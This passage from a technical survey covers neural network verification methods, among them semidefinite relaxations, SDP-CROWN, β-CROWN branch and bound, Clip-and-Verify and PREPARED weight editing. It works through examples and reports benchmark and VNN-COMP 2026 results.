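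The paper also works through a three-layer network that computes −|x1 − x2| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). SDP-CROWN raises the lower bound from −2 to the exact value, −√2. But this comparison uses interval arithmetic for the ranges. With ranges from back-substitution, the chords alone give −√2, so the looseness in this example comes only from the interval-arithmetic ranges.

### What a full semidefinite relaxation costs

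The formula for h comes from semidefinite programming (SDP), which optimises over matrices. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang start from the fact that a = ReLU(z) exactly when a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. They make all the constraints linear by replacing each product of two variables with a new variable, and they collect these new variables in a matrix P. On a real run of the network, P equals vvᵀ, where the vector v contains 1, the inputs and the activations. The relaxation replaces this equality with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex.

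Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the semidefinite relaxation with the same two neurons as the running example. On the original box of inputs, it gives f ≤ √2, while the triangle LP gives f ≤ 2 and the true maximum is 1. For a single ReLU, however, the triangle is at least as tight. For example, on the range [−1, 3], the semidefinite relaxation allows an activation of 0.87 at z = 0, while the triangle's chord allows 0.75. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from relating neurons to each other, and Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for random weights this advantage grows with the square root of the dimension.

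The matrix has a row for every input and every neuron. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that, for a network with n activations, standard interior-point solvers take time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. They wrote a solver whose memory use grows linearly with n. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, it proved 87.8% of images robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, while an LP proved 0.4%. Solving a single problem could take three hours on a GPU.

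Dathathri and colleagues also tested one of the small adversarially trained networks from the 22 CPU-year experiment. Their solver proved 79.2% of images robust at ε = 0.1, compared with 38% for the full set of LPs and 66% for the mixed-integer programs in that experiment. (Their table lists 34.4% for the mixed-integer programs, but that figure is the upper limit on the robust error.)

Another way to save memory is to write P as UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, needed at most ten columns. On the same network, for changes of Euclidean distance up to 1, they proved 762 of 1,000 images robust, taking 47 seconds per image. Solving the full set of LPs proved 209 robust, at 8 seconds per image. An attack failed on 774 images, so at most that many are robust.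 The low-rank method's running time still grows roughly with the cube of the network's size.

Depth causes a separate problem for interior-point solvers, which rely on some permitted matrix having only positive eigenvalues (strict feasibility). Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested for this condition on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. Even with 512-bit arithmetic, the solver completed the test for 98% of problems with 8 layers, 18% with 10 and none with 16. At 10 layers and above, the results it did produce indicated that strict feasibility was lost. Their five modified formulations solved 88% of the verification problems that existing methods could not.

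### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

The SDP-CROWN experiments used networks retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on this factor, which can prove robustness by itself if the original label's lead is large enough. The table gives verified accuracy, the share of 200 test images that were correctly classified and proved robust, with the average time per image on a V100 GPU:

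| Network | Euclidean radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Spectral norms only | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (201 s) | 39% | 49% (12 s) |
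| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% (4.4 s) | 17.5% (146 s) | 33% | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 30.5% (133 s) | 39.5% | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

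The last network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full semidefinite relaxation. SDP-CROWN took at most about three times as long as α-CROWN and proved many more images robust. But much of this success comes from how the networks were trained, since using the spectral norms alone also beat α-CROWN on every network and took about a second or less.

The full semidefinite method of Chiu and Zhang could run only on the fully connected network, where it verified 53% of images and SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. The full method took 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds. SDP-CROWN therefore recovers only part of the tightness of the full relaxation.

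### Why rotated ellipsoids cause trouble

Training for a small Lipschitz constant also lowers accuracy. The MNIST ConvSmall network classifies 87.5% of test images correctly, while an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture reaches 98.5%. The product of spectral norms is 1.14 for the ConvSmall network trained this way and 1,132 for the ordinary one. A ball whose radius grows by a factor of 1,132 gives the verifier almost no useful information.

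An ellipsoid can fit better than a ball because it has a separate width along each axis. But a weight matrix generally rotates it, and SDP-CROWN then encloses the rotated ellipsoid in a new one aligned with the axes. Take the layer

z1 = (x1 + x2)/2 and z2 = (3·x1 − x2)/2,

with x in the unit disc. The pre-activations fill a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The half-axes of the enclosing ellipse are 0.85 and 1.90, and in its worst direction it is 1.62 times as wide as the tilted one. (The paper uses this layer too, but the ellipse it reports, with half-axes of 0.55 and 1.94, is too narrow to contain the true set.)

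The choice of set determines the constant t in a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + t:

| Set used for z1 and z2 | Smallest sound constant t |
|---|---|
| Box of ranges | 1.144 |
| Disc of radius 1.62 | 1.144 |
| Ellipse along the axes | 1.042 |
| That ellipse and the box together | 1.027 |
| Tilted ellipse | 1 |

The worst-case widening equals the ratio between the largest and smallest stretching factors of the suitably scaled weight matrix. This ratio has no upper limit, because a layer can flatten the set almost completely in some direction. The running example's layer stretches every direction by √2, so a disc remains a disc and there is no widening.

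### Keeping the rotated set

The 2026 version by Chiu and colleagues, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid by describing it as the set of all Wx + b with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. It uses this constraint together with the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid.

Each neuron now has its own multiplier λ_j, and the verifier must compute an upper bound on the sum of λ_j z_j² over the tilted ellipsoid. If x lies in the unit ball and z = Wx, this sum is xᵀMx, where M = Wᵀdiag(λ)W, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of M. Enforcing this bound exactly would again require solving a large semidefinite program. The original SDP-CROWN instead uses the squared spectral norm of W times the largest multiplier as the bound, which ignores how W and the multipliers interact.

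The new version instead bounds the largest eigenvalue of M by the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In the example, λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 1/3 give λ1z1² + λ2z2² = x1² + x2²/3, so M is diagonal, its largest row sum is 1, and t is exactly 1. In general, off-diagonal entries make the row sums too large, and the verifier reduces this error by tuning a scaling factor for each input.

For a convolutional layer, most entries of M are zero, because two pixels interact only if some window contains both. With 4 × 4 windows, a row of M has at most 49 nonzero entries per input channel, and the GPU code computes only these.

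The second change addresses functional loss: affine-image SDP-CROWN tunes the slopes freely, along with the multipliers. The original SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which sets them for the box. Suppose the pre-activations fill a disc of radius 2 around (1, 0). The chords for the enclosing box have slopes of 3/4 and 1/2 and give the bound a1 + a2 ≤ 4.30. Keeping these slopes but fitting the constant to the disc lowers the bound to 3.92. Changing both slopes to 1/2 and fitting the constant again gives 3.83, the true maximum.

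### Results on ordinarily and adversarially trained networks

Chiu and colleagues tested five networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant, using RTX 4090 GPUs. Branch-and-bound methods had 150 seconds per problem. BICCOS, the cutting-plane method that learns from case splits, was the strongest earlier method with branching:

| Network | Euclidean radius | Attack limit | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Affine-image version with branching |
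|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
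| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

α-CROWN verified at most 5% on any of these networks, and the spectral norms verified nothing.

The paper reports improvements of "17% to 57.5%" without branching and 27% to 63.5% with it, measured in percentage points over the best earlier method on each network. Without branching, the smallest gain is 51.5 − 34.5 = 17 points and the largest is 90.5 − 33 = 57.5. The same two networks give the smallest and largest gains with branching. The version without branching verified between 1.5 and 2.9 times as many images as the best earlier method.

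On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new version gained 2 to 11.5 points over SDP-CROWN. It used the same balls as the original on these networks, so affine images did not contribute to the gains. With branching, it came within 2 points of the attack limit on all nine.

On the five other networks, the experiments applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, where the input ball makes it exact. At a later layer, the starting ellipsoid would contain unreachable points, and the constraint would carry that error forward. The method currently supports only ReLU networks. Its theorem also covers inputs in a box, but all reported tests use Euclidean distance. For the running example on its original box, the formula gives f ≤ √2, the same as the full semidefinite relaxation, while the joint linear constraint gives the exact bound of 1.

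## Branch and bound at the 2026 verification competition

Every relaxation so far gives one bound for the whole input set. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one. The property holds if it holds in every part, so the verifier discards the parts it has proved and divides the others again. Branch and bound can go beyond the single-neuron limit because each part gets its own, tighter relaxation.

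### Splitting the input box

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, the chords give an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is 1. Suppose the verifier cuts the box at x1 = 0 and looks at the half with x1 in [0, 1]. Both pre-activations now run from −1 to 2. The new bound depends on whether the verifier updates its chords:

- With the old ranges of [−2, 2], the chords add up to x1 + 2, so the bound on f is still 2.
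- With recomputed ranges of [−1, 2], each chord is 2(z + 1)/3. They add up to 4(x1 + 1)/3, so f ≤ (x1 + 4)/3, which is at most 5/3.

The other half also gives 2 with the old ranges and 5/3 with new ones, so all of the improvement comes from recomputing the ranges.

Cutting both halves at x2 = 0 gives four squares of side 1, each with a bound of 3/2. In general, a square of side s in a corner of the box has a bound of 1 + s/2, so the bound approaches 1 as the squares shrink but never reaches it. To prove that f stays below 1.1, a verifier could keep quartering every square whose bound is not yet below 1.1. After each round except the last, only the four squares at the corners of the box need further splitting. The proof ends with 40 squares, the smallest with side 1/8.

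Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving every input range produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2^3072 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

Anderson and colleagues prove that partitioning the input set cannot loosen the LP bound, but that finding the best cut into two parts is NP-hard. They therefore choose the cut that minimises a worst-case limit on the error. This cut has a closed form and is generally not parallel to the axes.

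### Splitting neurons

A verifier can also split an unstable neuron into two cases, on (a = z) and off (a = 0), neither of which needs a chord.

Splitting one neuron is not enough in the running example. With the first neuron on, f equals x2 + a2, and the second neuron's chord gives f ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which reaches 2 at (1, 1). Recomputing the ranges doesn't help, because z2 still takes every value from −2 to 2 when z1 ≥ 0. The case with the first neuron off also gives a bound of 2. If the verifier splits both neurons, f equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1 in the four cases, and the bound is exactly 1, which splitting the input into any finite number of boxes can't achieve.

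Since an unhelpful split doubles the work, verifiers rank the candidate neurons before splitting. The BaBSR heuristic quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes bounds for the best few candidates before choosing one.

### Enforcing a split with multipliers

Back-substitution ends by minimising a linear function over the whole box, but each combination of neurons being on or off covers only part of it. Splitting can therefore give a worse bound than not splitting. With both neurons on, f = x1, whose minimum over the box is −1, and the other three cases also give −1. α-CROWN had already found the exact lower bound, 0, without any splits.

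The missing information is that z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 together imply x1 ≥ 0. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds it through multipliers. Where a split requires z ≥ 0, subtracting βz with β ≥ 0 can only lower the output, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the output. Where a split requires z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead. With both neurons on,

f ≥ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2) = (1 − β1 − β2)x1 + (β2 − β1)x2.

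With β1 = β2 = 1/2, the right side is 0 everywhere, so the bound is exact again. The same multipliers work in the other three cases.

In a deeper network, the multiplier changes one coefficient when the backward pass reaches the split neuron. Back-substitution then continues as usual, so the pass takes about as long as in CROWN. As in GCP-CROWN, the verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α.

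The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. If x1 lies in [1/2, 1], each neuron can be off, but both cannot be off together, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 1. In the case with both off, f = −x1, and two equal multipliers give

f ≥ −x1 + 2βx1 = (2β − 1)x1.

This bound grows without limit as β increases, which proves that the case is empty. CROWN alone would return −1, with no neuron left to split. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with CROWN is therefore complete only with an LP solver, whereas β-CROWN needs no solver.

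They tested β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows averages for two of the networks:

| Method | Base network: time | Cases | Timeouts | Deep network: time | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Optimised slopes, no multipliers | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
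| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the base network, the LP solver handled about one case every two seconds, while β-CROWN with the same heuristic handled more than 2,000 per second. The figures in the first two rows come from earlier papers, so the hardware may differ. The value of tighter bounds is clearer on the deep network, where β-CROWN needed about a twelfth as many cases as optimised slopes without multipliers.

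A verifier can also stop branch and bound early and use the worst bound among the remaining cases. On the four fully connected MNIST networks used to test PRIMA, β-CROWN used splitting to prove 699, 620, 774 and 735 of 1,000 images robust, which is 84 to 192 more than PRIMA proved with joint constraints. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, β-CROWN proved 70.5% of images robust in 21 seconds each, while the semidefinite solver of Dathathri and colleagues proved 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image.

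### Stale ranges in large networks

β-CROWN can in principle recompute every range in every case, with separate slopes and multipliers for each one. In a large network this takes too long, because every case would need a backward pass from each of thousands of neurons.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers therefore compute the ranges once, before splitting, and reuse them in every case. The bounds then improve less than they could, as in the running example with x1 in [0, 1], so the verifier has to split more often.

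Clip-and-Verify reuses the results of the verifier's first backward passes, which bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs. If the verifier stores these functions, it can re-evaluate them over a smaller box with the usual closed form, without another backward pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case and re-evaluation takes 0.3 seconds.

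Re-evaluation is less precise than a new backward pass, because the stored functions come from the old chords. In the running example, re-evaluation gives the exact range [−1, 2] for the first-layer neurons on the half-box. But for a second-layer neuron with pre-activation f − 1/2, the stored upper bound is the constant 3/2, so re-evaluation still gives 3/2, while a new backward pass would give 7/6.

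### Clipping the box

Re-evaluation needs a smaller input box, which a neuron split does not directly provide. Clip-and-Verify derives one from linear constraints. If a split requires z ≤ 0, the neuron's linear lower bound must also be at most 0, which is a linear constraint on the inputs. *Relaxed clipping* computes the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying this constraint.

If the first neuron is off on the half-box with x1 in [0, 1], then x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at least 0, x2 can be at most 0, and the box shrinks to [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. The range of z2 narrows from [−1, 2] to [0, 2], so the second neuron must be on and needs no chord. The upper bound on f falls from 4/3 to the exact value, 1.

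Output bounds also provide constraints. Suppose the verifier has to prove that f stays below 3/2. On the half-box, it already has the bound f ≤ (x1 + 4)/3. This proves the property wherever x1 is below 1/2, so only the inputs with x1 in [1/2, 1] remain. The new ranges are [−1/2, 2], and the bound becomes 0.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 1.4. The verifier has therefore proved the property on the whole half-box without another split.

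For one constraint, relaxed clipping has a closed form for each input and gives the smallest possible box. With several constraints, the algorithm clips with each one in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. When splitting the input box, Zhou and colleagues clip after the split so that both halves can use the parent's constraint.

A box can still lose information from a constraint. On the original box, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 doesn't limit either input by itself, so relaxed clipping changes nothing. But if a deeper neuron has the linear upper bound 2·x1 + x2, the constraint lowers the maximum of that bound from 3 to 1, because 2·x1 + x2 = x1 + (x1 + x2).

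*Complete clipping* finds this tighter value by applying a multiplier to each neuron's bound. For any β ≥ 0, the neuron is at most

2·x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2) = (2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2,

and the maximum over the box is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. This function bends only at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient changes sign, so the best multiplier must be at a bend or at 0. With n inputs, the algorithm sorts the n possible bends and finds the best one in time proportional to n log n. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

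Zhou and colleagues compared this procedure with the LP solver Gurobi, which they limited to 10 iterations. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. A large network still has too many neurons to apply the procedure to all of them, so the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores and re-evaluates the rest over the clipped box.

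### What clipping saves

On three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input box, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by between 48% and 96%. The sets are lsnc, on the stability of controllers, ACAS Xu, and nn4sys, on networks that replace parts of computer systems:

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
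| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction is for lsnc. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed only a few more subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. The number of properties proved hardly changed on these benchmarks because α,β-CROWN already solved almost all of them.

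Clipping made more difference on harder control problems. In one, the verifier must prove that a simulated quadrotor is stable over a large region of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. With a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

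On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the gains were smaller. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Clipping combined with the cutting planes of BICCOS proved 131 of at most 168 properties that could be true on CIFAR-100, and 144 of at most 157 on TinyImageNet. Clipping also works for networks with activations other than ReLU. On a small vision transformer, it halved the average time and removed nearly 45% of the subproblems.

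### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared verifiers that use these techniques on the same set of problems. The report by Ladner and colleagues lists 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines, two of which had a GPU. The time limits within a benchmark generally added up to six hours or less.

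For each benchmark, the organisers divided a tool's points by those of the best tool and multiplied by 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances had the same weight as one with 1,080. The maximum total was 2,400. Tools received no bonus for speed.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
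| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it after penalties for wrong answers. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, which had six more benchmarks, and Vibecheck was again second.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to write Vibecheck in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slopes and mixed-integer programs, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". More than half of its 65-point deficit to α,β-CROWN comes from one benchmark on traffic signs, where every solved instance was solved by finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found 36 and Vibecheck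 found 22. In proving properties, Vibecheck came within 2% of α,β-CROWN, which several research groups had developed over years.

### How far verification gets without splitting

SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is a deliberately basic verifier that never splits. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property.

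SuperSimple's attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's. But SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Missing results, rather than splitting, explain part of this difference. SuperSimple has results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks, and 375 of the properties α,β-CROWN proved were on the other eight. On the 16 shared benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN (544 against 1,607).

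SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN had one, so some of its α-CROWN runs may simply have run out of time. In addition, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programs as well as splits. The size of the gap varies greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proved, SuperSimple | Proved, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
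| Distribution shifts on MNIST | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 161 | 418 |
| Networks with extra unstable neurons (Relusplitter) | 28 | 96 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 0 | 266 |

The last row overstates the benefit of splitting, because the organisers of those two benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could prove. On the other shared benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 41% as many properties as α,β-CROWN. Splitting was almost unnecessary in the malware benchmark.

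Another entrant, Agate, took the opposite approach, combining interval arithmetic with input splitting on a GPU. It scored zero because a bug made its counterexamples invalid, but it proved 85 ACAS Xu properties, 31 more than SuperSimple. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so many splits can compensate for very loose bounds.

### Certifiably trained networks that remain hard

A new benchmark shows that exact verification is still slow for the best networks produced by certified training, which is meant to make networks easier to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took about 35 days of computing.

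| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

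The timeouts are so frequent that it is unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's. But if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%.

The competition used 60 of these queries, ten per network, and deliberately included hard ones. Three of each network's ten had timed out at 1,000 seconds, and another three had taken at least 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT solved 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved none of the properties.

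## PREPARED: bounds that stay valid while the weights change

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the network needs correcting, but ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee that the new weights satisfy the property. Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, computes the new weights together with a proof that they do. Given a network, a set of inputs and linear limits on the outputs, it searches for the smallest change to the weights and biases that keeps the outputs within the limits for every input in the set. Tao and Thakur call this problem provable editing. A small change should preserve most of what the network has learned.

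Choosing the weights is difficult because one choice has to work for infinitely many inputs. A verifier covers all of these inputs by bounding each neuron, but the relaxations described so far all assume constant weights.

### Ranges wide enough for every edit

Suppose a single neuron computes a = ReLU(wx + b) for x between 1 and 2. Initially w = 1 and b = 0, so the output ranges from 1 to 2, but the property requires it to be at most 1. If |w − 1| + |b| measures the size of an edit, the smallest sufficient edit sets w = 0.5 and keeps b = 0, because lowering w by 0.1 lowers the largest output by 0.2, twice as much as lowering b by 0.1.

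A verifier would bound this neuron from above with the chord, which needs a constant range for the pre-activation z = wx + b. While w and b can still change, that range has to cover every edit the solver might choose. If each parameter may move by at most 1, then w lies in [0, 2] and b in [−1, 1], so z lies in [−1, 5]. The chord is then 5(z + 1)/6, which is at most 1 only when z is at most 0.2. The smallest edit that achieves this sets w to 0.1, which lowers the output to between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the limit of 1.

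The result depends heavily on how much change the solver allows:

| Largest change allowed per parameter | Range of z | Total change with the chord | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0, 3.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | [−1, 5] | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 2 | [−4, 8] | 3.5 | always 0 |
| 10 | [−28, 32] | no solution | – |

An allowance of 0.5 gives the right answer, because the neuron then stays on under every permitted edit and needs no chord. But nobody knows the right allowance before finding the edit. Tao and Thakur let each parameter change by up to 10 in their experiments. With that allowance, the chord is still at 4.8 even at the most negative values, w = −9 and b = −10, where the real output would be 0.

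### An upper bound as a variable

PREPARED does without the chord. It gives the linear program (LP) a variable z̄ for the upper bound on the pre-activation and a variable ā for the upper bound on the activation, and requires

ā ≥ 0 and ā ≥ z̄.

In the triangle relaxation, the same two inequalities bound the activation from below. There, a is the activation at one particular input, so an LP that maximises a also needs the chord as an upper bound. In PREPARED, ā is itself an upper bound on the activation for all inputs in the set. Since a ReLU never decreases, its largest value is max(z̄, 0), and any ā at or above that is valid. An unnecessarily high ā is still sound, but it makes the output limit harder to meet.

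The valid pairs (z̄, ā) form the ReLU's epigraph, which the two inequalities describe exactly for every z̄, so PREPARED needs no constant range.

PREPARED also approximates in the opposite direction from a verifier. A verifier's LP must contain everything the network can produce and may contain more, whereas PREPARED's LP must contain only valid bounds and may omit some. Omitting valid bounds can make the edit larger than necessary or leave the LP without a solution, but it can never make a wrong edit look correct.

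### The lower bound and its fixed slope

A floor a̲ for the activation is valid if it is at most max(z̲, 0), where z̲ is the lower bound on the pre-activation. This means that a̲ ≤ z̲ or a̲ ≤ 0. The pairs that satisfy this condition form the ReLU's hypograph, which is not convex, and linear constraints cannot express the "or". PREPARED therefore uses only part of the hypograph, by setting

a̲ = c·z̲, with a constant c between 0 and 1.

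α-CROWN uses these same sound lower lines but can tune their slopes. In PREPARED, z̲ is already a variable, so making the slope c a variable too would put a product of two variables into the LP.

A poor choice of c can make the LP change the parameters more than necessary or leave it with no solution. Suppose the neuron above must output at least 3. With c = 1, the LP requires w + b ≥ 3, a total change of 2, which is the true minimum. With c = 1/2, it requires w + b ≥ 6, a change of 5. With c = 0, the lower bound is always 0, so the LP has no solution. But c = 1 is a poor choice for a neuron that is off. If b = −3 and the output must be at least 0, the property holds for any weights, yet the LP still requires w + b ≥ 0 and changes the parameters by 2.

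For tanh and sigmoid, neither the epigraph nor the hypograph is convex, so PREPARED restricts both bounds in a similar way. It also covers the ELU, which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with the curve α(e^z − 1). The lower bound for the ELU is a tangent, and the proof assumes that the ELU is convex. It is for the usual α = 1, but for α above 1 some tangents cross the function, which makes the bound unsound.

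### Products of an input and a variable weight

The pre-activation contains the product xw, where x can be any value in its range and w is an LP variable. Interval arithmetic picks an end of x's range according to the sign of w, but here the edit may change the sign. PREPARED uses both ends. For a constant range [x̲, x̄], it bounds the product from above by v̄ and from below by v̲, with

v̄ ≥ x̲w and v̄ ≥ x̄w,

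v̲ ≤ x̲w and v̲ ≤ x̄w.

As a function of w, the largest value of xw is max(x̲w, x̄w), which is convex, and the smallest is min(x̲w, x̄w), which is concave. The first and second pairs of inequalities therefore describe exactly the epigraph of the maximum and the hypograph of the minimum, respectively, whatever the sign of w. The bounds also change with the weight. For x in [1, 2] and w = 0.5, the best bounds are 0.5 and 1. If w were instead a second input to the LP with the constant range [0, 2], the product could be anywhere from 0 to 4, whatever the value of w.

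The complete LP for the one-neuron example is to minimise |w − 1| + |b| subject to

v̄ ≥ w, v̄ ≥ 2w, z̄ = v̄ + b, ā ≥ 0, ā ≥ z̄ and ā ≤ 1.

Its solution is w = 0.5 and b = 0, with all three bounds equal to 1. This is the smallest possible edit, and it stays the same for any allowance of at least 0.5. (Tao and Thakur leave open how to measure the total change. If the measure is the largest change to any one parameter, the LP gives w = 2/3 and b = −1/3.)

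An affine layer with m inputs and n outputs needs 4mn of these inequalities, plus 2n equations that add up the products and the biases. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is about 4 million constraints.

### Why later layers keep their weights

After the first edited layer, the bounds on the activations are variables. If the weights of later layers were variables too, an inequality such as v̄ ≥ x̄w would multiply two variables, and the problem would no longer be an LP. PREPARED avoids this by freezing the weights of all later layers at their original values. The sign of each weight is then known, and the ordinary interval rules become linear equations in the bound variables. The biases of later layers can still change, because they are only added.

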